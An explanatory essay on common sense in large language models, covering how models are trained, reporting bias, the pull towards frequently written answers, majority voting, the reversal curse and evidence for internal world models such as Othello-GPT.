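# Common sense in large language models and the case for supervision by domain experts

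## What common sense is and how language models are trained

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Even the best LLMs of 2026 get some very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in front had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but several models from different companies answered incorrectly.

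Critics draw two claims from failures of this kind. The first is that a system that learns from text lacks the everyday and professional knowledge people gain by dealing with the world, so it makes mistakes wherever the answer depends on that knowledge. The second is that domain experts, people with training and practice in the relevant field, must supply the missing knowledge by supervising the model's work. The second claim does not follow from the first, because if common sense is all a model lacks, any attentive adult can catch its mistakes, such as a wrong count of mugs. Experts are worth the extra cost only where the missing knowledge is specific to their field, including tacit knowledge that practitioners have never written down. The mug example is also weaker evidence for the first claim than it seems, because most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues recorded were errors of visual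 perception. A model may miscount steaming mugs because it perceives the image poorly, even if it has the relevant knowledge about mugs.

Neither claim implies that LLMs are weak in general, and any account of what they lack has to fit their success in mathematics as well as the example of the mugs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,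 which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his blog post on the Riemann news *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name from 2021 for programs that string words together by probability, and Aaronson added a note explaining the joke after many readers took the title at face value.

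### What counts as common sense

AI researchers have worried about common sense since the field's first years. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed a program called the advice taker. By McCarthy's definition, it would have common sense if it deduced for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people told it and what it already knew.

McCarthy's worked example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. His car is also at home. McCarthy wrote 16 premises in logical notation. Some are specific facts, such as that the desk is at home, that the home and the airport are both in the county, and that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. Others are general rules about what it means to be able to achieve something. The program uses these premises to derive its first action, which is to walk from the desk to the car.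 To avoid tailoring the premises to the problem, McCarthy required that all of them, apart from the goal and the man's present position, be things that any machine able to find its way around like a person would already have in memory.

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the meeting that McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". His serious objection, printed in the *Discussion of the Paper*, was that even a machine holding countless millions of facts would need a way to pick out the few that matter to the problem. For a trip to the airport, for example, a taxi might be cheaper, and the plan depends on when the flight leaves. McCarthy answered that he meant the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning, and that more complexity would be easy to add once someone had solved the conceptual difficulties.

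Bar-Hillel's question has outlived the advice taker. A present-day LLM holds an enormous stock of facts and can still fail to bring the right one to bear, as when it advises someone to walk to a nearby car wash and leave the car at home. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) sets 500 questions in which a tempting shortcut can clash with a constraint of this sort, and at least one of the models in the study failed 211 of them. (The failure rate of any single model may be far lower; the count includes a question as soon as one model misses it.)

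*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) reviewed more than half a century of such work and found progress "frustratingly slow". No program of the time could handle the full range of questions such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, or whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Some programs relied on word statistics. In June 2015 Google Translate put "The telephone is working" into correct German, but it translated "The telephone on the desk is working" as if the telephone were labouring, because three extra words separated "telephone" from the verb.

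Davis and Marcus wrote two years before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, so their verdict on Google Translate does not apply to these models. Their conjecture that common sense has a "long tail" still applies, because it concerns text and not any particular program. The tail is a vast number of facts that people rarely state, such as that a robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it. People rarely need any one of these facts, but they need some fact of this kind all the time.

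In a later essay, *AI's hardest problem?*, Marcus and Davis defined common sense as the basic knowledge we expect ordinary people to have, such as that people don't like losing money. Under this definition common sense is a set of facts, whereas McCarthy had defined it as an ability to draw consequences. The car-wash mistake suggests that both the facts and the ability matter. Common sense can be defined to include both, as the knowledge of ordinary objects, people and events that most adults use without stating it.

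Whether most adults share common sense can be tested. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) had 2,046 people each rate 50 of 4,407 short English statements, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would. Raters split 12 to 9 on "Eighty percent of success is showing up." The researchers then divided the raters at random into halves and scored each statement by how widely each half shared it. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of that shortfall must be noise, since each half supplied only about a dozen ratings per statement. But the disagreement was also partly systematic, as people shared plain facts more than opinions, by about nine points out of a hundred, and literal statements more than figures of speech.

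Most tests of common sense in LLMs don't allow for any of this, because every question has one right answer, chosen by the test's author. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of such answers, so part of a high score may show only that the model's answers match the author's opinions. They instead score the model as one more survey respondent, which does well if it both agrees with the majority and correctly predicts what the majority thinks. By that measure, 25 of 35 models scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B from April 2024, scored higher than 64.5% of the participants. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to the models of December 2026.

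The criticism of answer keys has held up better, though it applies less widely than the paper's framing suggests. Nearly two thirds of the statements are opinions, many of them aphorisms. A single right answer is unfair for sayings and much social judgement, but fair for questions about objects and physical events. Nobody disputes, for example, that sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot. A test that mixes both kinds of question should report how much people agree on each item.

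### How developers train a language model

A small separate program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes a family of six models, the larger of which use a list of 250,624 tokens. The team released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models, which the largest AI companies do not do, so K2-Horizon gives an unusually full view of how a 2026 model was trained.

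The first and longest stage is next-token prediction. For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list, given all the tokens before it. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually stands at position $t$. Say the text reads "She put the kettle on the stove". If the model gave "stove" a probability of 0.6, that position adds 0.51 to the loss (using natural logarithms); if it gave "stove" only 0.01, the position adds 4.61. After each batch of text the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, billions of them, so that the sum falls a little. Over a large body of text the lowest possible loss belongs to a model whose probabilities match how often each continuation really follows. The formula has no term for truth. It rewards knowledge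 of kettles only so far as that knowledge helps to predict what people write about them.

The largest K2-Horizon model was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens, and then on about 1.9 trillion more in a stage developers call mid-training. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses longer and more carefully chosen material, including records of AI agents at work. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models in general now have such a stage. Roughly 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens are synthetic, meaning that software generated them, so the model did not learn only from text found on the internet.

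A model that has had only this training continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training teaches it to answer. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), sorts post-training methods by how the model's answers are judged. In supervised fine-tuning, they aren't judged; the model learns to predict example answers, token by token, with much the same loss as before. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network often learns to imitate their ratings and then grades the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answers, for instance by running the model's code or comparing its result with the known solution. This has become the usual way to train reasoning, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports, and it is spreading to tasks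 where answers can only be graded against a written marking scheme.

The K2 Team used it on five copies of its largest model, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when it should. Each copy acted in a test environment such as a search engine or a simulated customer, a verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the copies and finished with a round of supervised fine-tuning. (It calls the copies "domain experts". They are networks, and have nothing to do with the human experts of the second claim.)

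A language model in 2026 still produces one token at a time from a set of probabilities, but those probabilities now depend partly on which outputs passed a test or completed a task, as well as on the text the model learned to predict. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces this change from human ratings in 2022, through OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which was trained to reason in long chains, to the flagship models of mid-2026, which are evaluated mainly on long tasks that they carry out themselves.

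The K2 Team writes that pre-training supplies most of a model's knowledge and that post-training "sharpens" the model in selected domains. Verma agrees, in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". His own runs used a handful of processors and fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about training at the largest laboratories. Together, the two accounts support a weaker version of the critics' first claim, that even after post-training, most of what a model knows comes from text prediction.

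Sharpening can also make models worse at everyday reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), from Keio University, compared models trained to reason at length with models that were not, and found that the reasoning models often did worse where everyday inference departs from formal logic. For example, "Some of the guests have left" ordinarily implies that others are still there, but in formal logic it is also true if everyone has left. One plausible explanation is that verifiable rewards need an answer key, which mathematics and programming have but the statements that divided Nguyen and colleagues' raters lack.

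### Errors of direction and errors that repeat

Two kinds of error matter most for deciding whether a model needs supervision. One is the directional error, an answer that gets the sign of an effect wrong, swaps cause and effect, or recommends the opposite of the right action. For example, a shop raises the price of its umbrellas and asks a model how sales will change. If the model predicts a fall of 5% and sales fall by 8%, it has the size wrong. If it predicts a rise, it has made a directional error, and the shop will order more stock when it should order less. "Directional error" is not an established technical term, but the idea is old. Davis and Marcus list reasoning about the direction of change among the few parts of common sense that researchers had automated by 2015.

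Systematic error, by contrast, is a standard notion in statistics, where it also goes by the name of bias. It is error that leans the same way each time. Write the $i$-th answer to a question as

$$a_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\theta$ is the true value, $b$ is a constant lean and $\varepsilon_i$ is random scatter around zero. Averaging many answers shrinks the scatter and leaves $b$ untouched. Suppose a repair takes 40 minutes and a model, asked a hundred times, gives figures scattered around 25. The average will be a very steady 25.

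These two kinds of error can occur separately. A model may get a direction wrong once by chance, and the repair estimate is biased but doesn't reverse a direction. When a model picks the wrong direction more often than not, taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the result worse. If it is wrong in 60% of independent runs, a majority vote over 101 runs will be wrong about 98% of the time. Repeated votes will nearly always agree, which will look like confidence. Correcting the error takes information from outside those runs, such as a measurement, a program that can check the result, or a person who knows the answer.

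## How training on text tilts answers towards what is often written

Next-token prediction can produce this kind of constant bias. Training rewards a model for matching how often people write something, but people write about some things far more often than they happen, and about others far less. When an unusual detail in a question should change the answer, that detail has to outweigh everything the model has learned about how similar questions usually continue.

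The first step does little harm on its own. The loss measures how well a model predicts each token from all the preceding text, so a perfect predictor would use every detail in a question. Real models fall short of that, especially when little of their training text resembled the question, and in those cases the general frequencies of text influence the answer more.

### What people leave unwritten

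The mismatch in the second step is called reporting bias. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term for the gap between how common things are in reality and how often people describe them. In its counts from about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. The phrase "was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1, and writers mentioned somebody's eyes about 390 times as often as somebody's spleen.

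Counting how often text mentions something can reverse a comparison. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 101,000 times and aeroplanes 83 times, but the text studied mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. A program that judged danger by these mentions would wrongly rank planes as more dangerous than motorcycles, and more text of the same kind would not correct the error.

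Gordon and Van Durme traced the gap to two habits. Speakers leave out what the listener already knows, so nobody mentions "the man with two legs". The philosopher Paul Grice made this habit into a maxim of conversation. People also write about what matters to them, which is why a scratch on someone's arm goes unreported even though it is unusual. Some knowledge hardly ever gets written down, such as the fact that you can't grab something out of reach.

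A model can still learn some common sense from text because, as the two researchers also noticed, writing reveals obvious facts indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass usually breaks. A program that counts short phrases misses both clues, but a model trained to predict whole passages can lower its loss by using them.

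Researchers have since tested this with colours. "Green banana" is more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, presumably because a banana's colour is worth mentioning only when it is unusual. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, ranked green first when asked the colour of most bananas. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reported that models of that generation amplified the bias, with answers that were on average 5 to 6% further from people's judgements than the phrase counts were.

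Larger models did much better. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) used the same 521 objects. For the 198 with a single typical colour, phrase counts gave the right colour 43.9% of the time and RoBERTa 42.9%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, reached 82.3% after five worked examples, and Google's PaLM of 2022 reached 80.8%. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), its answers moved towards human judgement and slightly away from the phrase counts. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that the bigger models had memorised longer passages stating the typical colour. Even so, the results show that a large enough model can often learn an object's typical colour from text, even when the text pairs the object with another colour more often, as books do with "green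 banana".

Colour is an easy case, though, and some models still show the bias. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examined four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and found that an imbalance in training frequency still predicted colour bias. Each standard deviation of imbalance multiplied the odds of bias by between 5.7 and 9.3, although imbalance predicted individual cases poorly. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines models trained on captioned pictures, which struggle with some kinds of reasoning that are basic to people, and attributes this to reporting bias in the captions. Trends across model and data sizes suggested that increasing either would not help, though the paper notes that these trends could break at much larger scales. Instructing caption writers to include the missing information showed promise. Scale therefore seems to overcome reporting bias where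 the obvious fact appears somewhere in the data, but to do little where writers consistently leave it out.

### How a common answer beats a correct one

The third step concerns questions that do contain the deciding detail. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, explain it with Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the input and $y$ a possible output, then

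$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is how probable the output is as a piece of text and $P(x \mid y)$ measures how well it fits the input. Take a task with one right answer, such as decoding a message in a simple cipher. $P(x \mid y)$ should then be zero for every wrong answer, and how common the answer is should make no difference. A neural network's estimates are never that exact. Wrong answers keep a little probability, and the common ones among them get a boost from $P(y)$.

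In one of the study's encoded sentences, some people's names "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded this as "were changed for security reasons", which differs by one letter and is far more like something a person would write. When the researchers put an unlikely word in an otherwise ordinary sentence like this, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the ordinary version more often than the correct one.

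The contest between the two words is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, because there the two influences simply add up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{changed} \mid x)}{P(\text{chanted} \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{changed})}{P(\text{chanted})} + \log\frac{P(x \mid \text{changed})}{P(x \mid \text{chanted})}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the text-based preference for "changed" is +4 in log-odds, or about 55 to 1. The coded letters point to "chanted", and the model's reading of them contributes −2.5. The total is +1.5, so the model still favours the wrong word at odds of about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. If its reading of the letters were firmer and contributed −6, the total would be −2 and the probability of the wrong word would fall to 12%.

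In the first case, the evidence cut the odds from 55 to 1 to less than 5 to 1, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant fact or missed the detail. Preferences of this size are plausible, since the effects in *Faithful-Patchscopes* are between 1.7 and 2.2 in log-odds for each standard deviation of imbalance. The same arithmetic may explain why models advise walking to the car wash, because people usually walk short distances. It may also explain why models sometimes get the direction of an economic effect wrong when a policy doesn't work as it usually does.

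In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey a large body of work on such mistakes and describe a related weakness in what psychologists call "inhibitory control". Models often stick to a learned pattern after the context has changed. Some of the studies they cite attribute such failures to the next-token objective, others to the way the network spreads its attention over a long input, and others to the lack of physical experience. The survey doesn't settle how much each contributes, and it describes the search for root causes as incomplete for several failures, including gaps in physical common sense. The log-odds account fits cases where the deciding detail is present and gets too little weight, but it doesn't explain every mistake about the physical world.

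### The evidence from ciphers and word lists

"Autoregression" means predicting each word from the ones before it, and McCoy and colleagues use "embers" to mean the traces that training on this leaves on tasks that have nothing to do with prediction. Their 11 tasks included reversing a list of words, counting, sorting, multiplying and converting English into Pig Latin. They gave these to five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. Most of the 11 tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well whatever the words are.

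To vary how likely the right answer was, they took sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the result into strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4, in its version of June 2023, did far worse on the shuffled strings:

| Task | Accuracy, likely answer | Accuracy, unlikely answer |
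|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters by 13 | 51% | 13% |

The models also did better on common tasks. People on the web often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 are also familiar. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with those three shifts and fewer than 3% with any other, although a shift of 12 is no harder than one of 13. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 could all multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32 reasonably well, because that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but they did poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. When GPT-4 could not decode a message at all, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The Bayesian account predicts this, because when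 a model has hardly any usable evidence, its answer depends almost entirely on $P(y)$.

These numbers are out of date, and even in 2024 they supported a narrower claim than people often take from them. McCoy and colleagues argued that unlikely answers are harder for a model than likely ones, and said explicitly that they were not claiming models can't produce them. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its cipher scores, but it still did better when the answer was likely. The team didn't give people the same tests, so we can't tell from the study how much more the models depend on probability than we do. Decoding a shuffled sentence about dogs and jungles also has no practical use. The test with a single planted word is closer to real use, where a document is ordinary except for one figure or name that matters.

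### Why asking again doesn't help

Majority voting backfires on questions that a model usually gets wrong, and it takes far fewer than 101 runs for this to show. If each try is independent and correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least four of seven tries are correct is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}p^k(1-p)^{7-k}$$

This comes to about 71% for $p = 0.6$, so voting helps, but only about 29% for $p = 0.4$. In the "chanted" example, the model gets the word right in 18% of single tries, so a majority of seven would be right only about 2% of the time.

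The 29% figure holds only if the wrong tries all give the same answer, or if only a full majority counts. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over a dozen answers, the correct one will usually still get the most votes. A tilt towards common text concentrates the mistakes on one popular alternative, so the correct answer loses this advantage.

Voting can also raise a model's overall test score while hiding a drop in accuracy on tilted questions. If a model gets each of 80 ordinary questions right with probability 0.9, and each of 20 tilted ones with probability 0.2, its expected score is 76. Seven-way voting raises the score to about 80, but accuracy on the tilted questions drops from 20% to 3%. Asking a different model may help to the extent that it doesn't share the tilt, but models trained on much the same web text may well share it.

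### The reversal curse

Word order in the training text also tilts a model's answers. A sentence that begins with a person's name and ends with the film she directed trains the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, each in 30 paraphrases, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". When the training sentences put the description first, the model could name the right person from the description 96.7% of the time. When questions reversed the training order, its accuracy was at most 0.1%. If the training sentences had put the name first, the model given the description assigned the right name no more probability than a random one.

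"The Reversal Curse" found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. When the fact was in the prompt, models reversed it easily. So the failure comes from how training stores facts, not from an inability to infer one statement from the other.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inverse. "Paris is a city" doesn't imply that a city is Paris, so a model that doesn't draw that conclusion has made no mistake. A fair test of the reversal curse uses the proper inverse relation, such as going from mother to son.

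Experiments in 2026 confirm that word order is the cause of reversal failures. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial data that separated the order of the words from the meaning of the relation, and found that models understood inverse relations well enough. When the training data showed facts in both orders, the gap between forward and reverse questions almost disappeared. Even trillions of tokens of web text leave many facts in a single order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law: a few items account for most mentions, and the great majority appear only rarely. Their remedy was to train on every text a second time in reverse, with names left intact.

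Such remedies may improve scores more than understanding. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, on invented facts. With ordinary next-token training, it scored near 0% on reverse questions. A variant that blanks out parts of a sentence and trains the model to restore them raised the score to 45% on questions about invented celebrities. The score was 0% if the model never had to restore the name during training. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained about as far apart as those of unrelated facts. The model therefore seems to have stored the two separately, although the team's probes could detect only simple, linear links.

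The results differ for facts that were in a large model's original training data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It first checked whether a model had stored each fact by having the model complete the passage leading up to it, then asked about the stored facts in both directions. In results from February 2026, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of forward questions and 74% of reverse ones when it had to answer without reasoning first. No model did worse on the reverse questions when given multiple-choice options, so the models had stored the link but had difficulty recalling it. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

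These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's 79% and 33%, since a celebrity's mother is usually much less well known than the subject of a Wikipedia article. Together, the experiments suggest that the curse is now a small effect for well-documented facts, and that reasoning nearly removes it. The curse was still close to total for facts learned from a few sentences in one order, at least in the small model that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested in 2026. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records should therefore check that the model can answer in both directions, or put the relevant record in the prompt.

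### What training on checkable tasks changes

When a program checks the answers during post-training, a rare correct answer receives as much reward as a common one, which directly counters the tilt towards what is often written. Training can also strengthen the model's use of the evidence, and models that learn to reason at length can spell out a message letter by letter before choosing a word.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study on OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. The model was nearly as accurate on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it built acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. On harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i", it was again less accurate on the rarer version, reverse alphabetical order.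 It also remained more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. On the shift cipher, its accuracy fell from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers.

The 47% comes from a model more than two years old, and free programs can decode ciphers, so the figure is weak evidence of what a system of December 2026 can do with a cipher. The reason any tilt remained is of more lasting interest, and McCoy and colleagues suggest two possibilities. One is that the model still generates its reasoning token by token, with the same pull towards likely text. The other is that, if the model compares several lines of reasoning, it may favour the one that ends in a more ordinary answer.

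Reinforcement learning also depends on the model sometimes producing the correct answer already. In the "chanted" example, the correct word appears in nearly one try out of five, so a checker will soon find it and reward it. If the balance were +9 in favour of the wrong word, the correct one would appear about once in 8,000 tries, and there would rarely be a success to reward. This is one way to understand Verma's slogan that reinforcement learning sharpens a model without expanding it.

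Reasoning before answering also helps with rare facts, up to a point. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the least visited fifth. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. When it answered at once, it could recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63% of the rare ones. Reasoning raised these figures to about 96% and 83%. These results illustrate Bar-Hillel's old objection, since the model holds the fact but has difficulty finding it. A wrong answer about something obscure may therefore look like a gap in the model's knowledge when a better prompt, or more time to reason, would have brought the answer out.

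Where no program can check the answer, developers often rely on human ratings and on reward models, which are networks trained to imitate those ratings. Both can reintroduce the tilt towards what is often written. Song and colleagues cite work in which training on human ratings amplified the raters' biases. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models and found that most gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English, even though reward models are supposed to judge quality. Part of this effect arose because the models scored positive words higher, and positive words are common. After a correction for that, the effect held in two of the ten models on a prompt asking for the "best" and in eight of ten on one asking for the "worst". The evidence is suggestive rather than strong, but it points to post-training weakening the pull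 of common text most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and least on questions whose answers only a person can judge.

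## Whether predicting text can produce a model of the world

A language model's tendency to favor common wording would do less harm if the model could also work out what a situation requires. For example, anyone who pictures a trip to the car wash sees that they need to bring the car. Working this out takes a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. Researchers disagree about whether next-token prediction can produce a world model, partly because they define the term differently.

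In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that helps to sort claims about world models. The lowest level is a table of memorised answers. A map of the solar system is better because it shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but it doesn't show where Earth will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Common sense often requires answering this last kind of question, about what would happen if something were different.

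### Arguments that text is not enough

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against the idea that predicting text can produce a model of the world in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk well enough, but when the other speaker writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

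Bender and Koller's argument has two premises. The first is that meaning is a link between the form of words and something outside language that people use them to talk about. The second is that the training text contains only form. If both are true, a model can't learn the link from any amount of text. Critics usually attack the second premise, because the order and choice of words carry a good deal of information about the things they describe. The bear was also a poor choice of example, because many people have written about bears and present-day LLMs can give sensible advice about them. Bender and Koller can reply that repeating useful advice isn't understanding it, but the argument is then about the word "understanding" and no longer helps predict which questions a model will get wrong. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model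 trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that text contains too little information to produce a model of the world. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, or about $10^{15}$ bytes in total. An LLM at the time was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, about a fiftieth as much data. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning have also written that a model trained only on language would stay far short of human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe".

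LeCun's byte count is weak evidence, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, so most of those bytes add little, and because people born blind grow up with ordinary common sense. His point about the kind of data is better. A child pushes a cup and sees it fall, whereas text mostly leaves out what everyone has already seen happen. But this applies less and less to the systems in use, since many current models also learn from images, and some, like K2-Horizon, learn from acting in test environments.

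A newer argument concerns other people rather than objects. In *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, an essay on the site Latent Space, Ankit Maloo (2026) imagines a new employee who wants an overworked designer, Priya, to review some mockups. ChatGPT drafts a polite message that ends with "no rush at all". A friend in finance thinks it is perfect. A colleague who has worked there for three years says not to send it, because Priya sorts her messages by urgency and this one will end up last. The colleague suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday and naming the specific problem.

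On Maloo's account, the expert asks how others will respond to a piece of work, while the outsider asks only whether it looks right. He compares the two situations to poker and chess. In chess everything relevant is on the board, and he expects LLMs to do well in fields like that, such as mathematics and much of programming. In poker, as in litigation or negotiation, the other side hides information and adapts to what you do. LLMs do badly there, he argues, because human raters judged their answers in isolation, and because the record of a negotiation leaves out most of the reasoning about what the other side might do. (The sociologist Harry Collins makes a related argument about learning a field by socialising with its practitioners.)

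The essay describes a plausible weakness but doesn't test for it. Priya is an invented character, and nobody compared the outcomes of the two messages. Her colleague's advantage is mostly local knowledge, which the employee could have typed into the prompt. Maloo accepts that a well-prompted model can identify the people involved and simulate their reactions, but he thinks it can't reliably notice, without a hint, that a polite request is a strategic situation. He proposes training models in environments where other agents react, and grading them on the outcome. If that would work, the limitation comes from the current training signal and not from language models as such. His example of strategic skill is itself a program, the poker player Pluribus.

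### The reply from prediction

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that learns to predict it well must learn about the world behind it. The loss function gives this view some support. Suppose that in a story Ana puts a key in a blue box, carries the box to the attic and, two pages later, goes looking for the key. After "she went up to the", a model that has kept track of the key will give "attic" a higher probability than one that relies only on which words usually follow that phrase. Training favours the first model, even though tracking objects is not an explicit training objective.

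Tracking the key helps a model lower its loss, but it may not be necessary, because a large collection of shortcuts might lower the loss nearly as much. Where the state of the world makes no difference to what people write, representing it does not lower the loss at all. Experiments can test whether a trained model tracks the state or relies on shortcuts, and the cleanest ones use small artificial worlds in which the researchers know the true state at every step.

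### What researchers found inside trained networks

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which players trap and flip each other's discs. A transcript of a game is a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5. The team trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The data contained no description of the board, the two colours or the flipping rule. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation, the team retrained it without games that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%.

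They then looked for the board inside the network with probes. A probe is a small, separate program trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, against roughly 26% when they read an untrained network. Mitchell was not convinced at first, because these probes were themselves small neural networks. As she explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), a powerful enough probe could work out the board from a record of the moves alone. She changed her mind after Neel Nanda and his collaborators published *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They had the probes classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. With that change, a linear probe, which is too simple to reconstruct a game, was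 right 99.5% of the time.

Even if a probe can read the board from the network's activity, the network might not use that information to choose moves. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, then compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the original predictions were scored against the same board. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in training.

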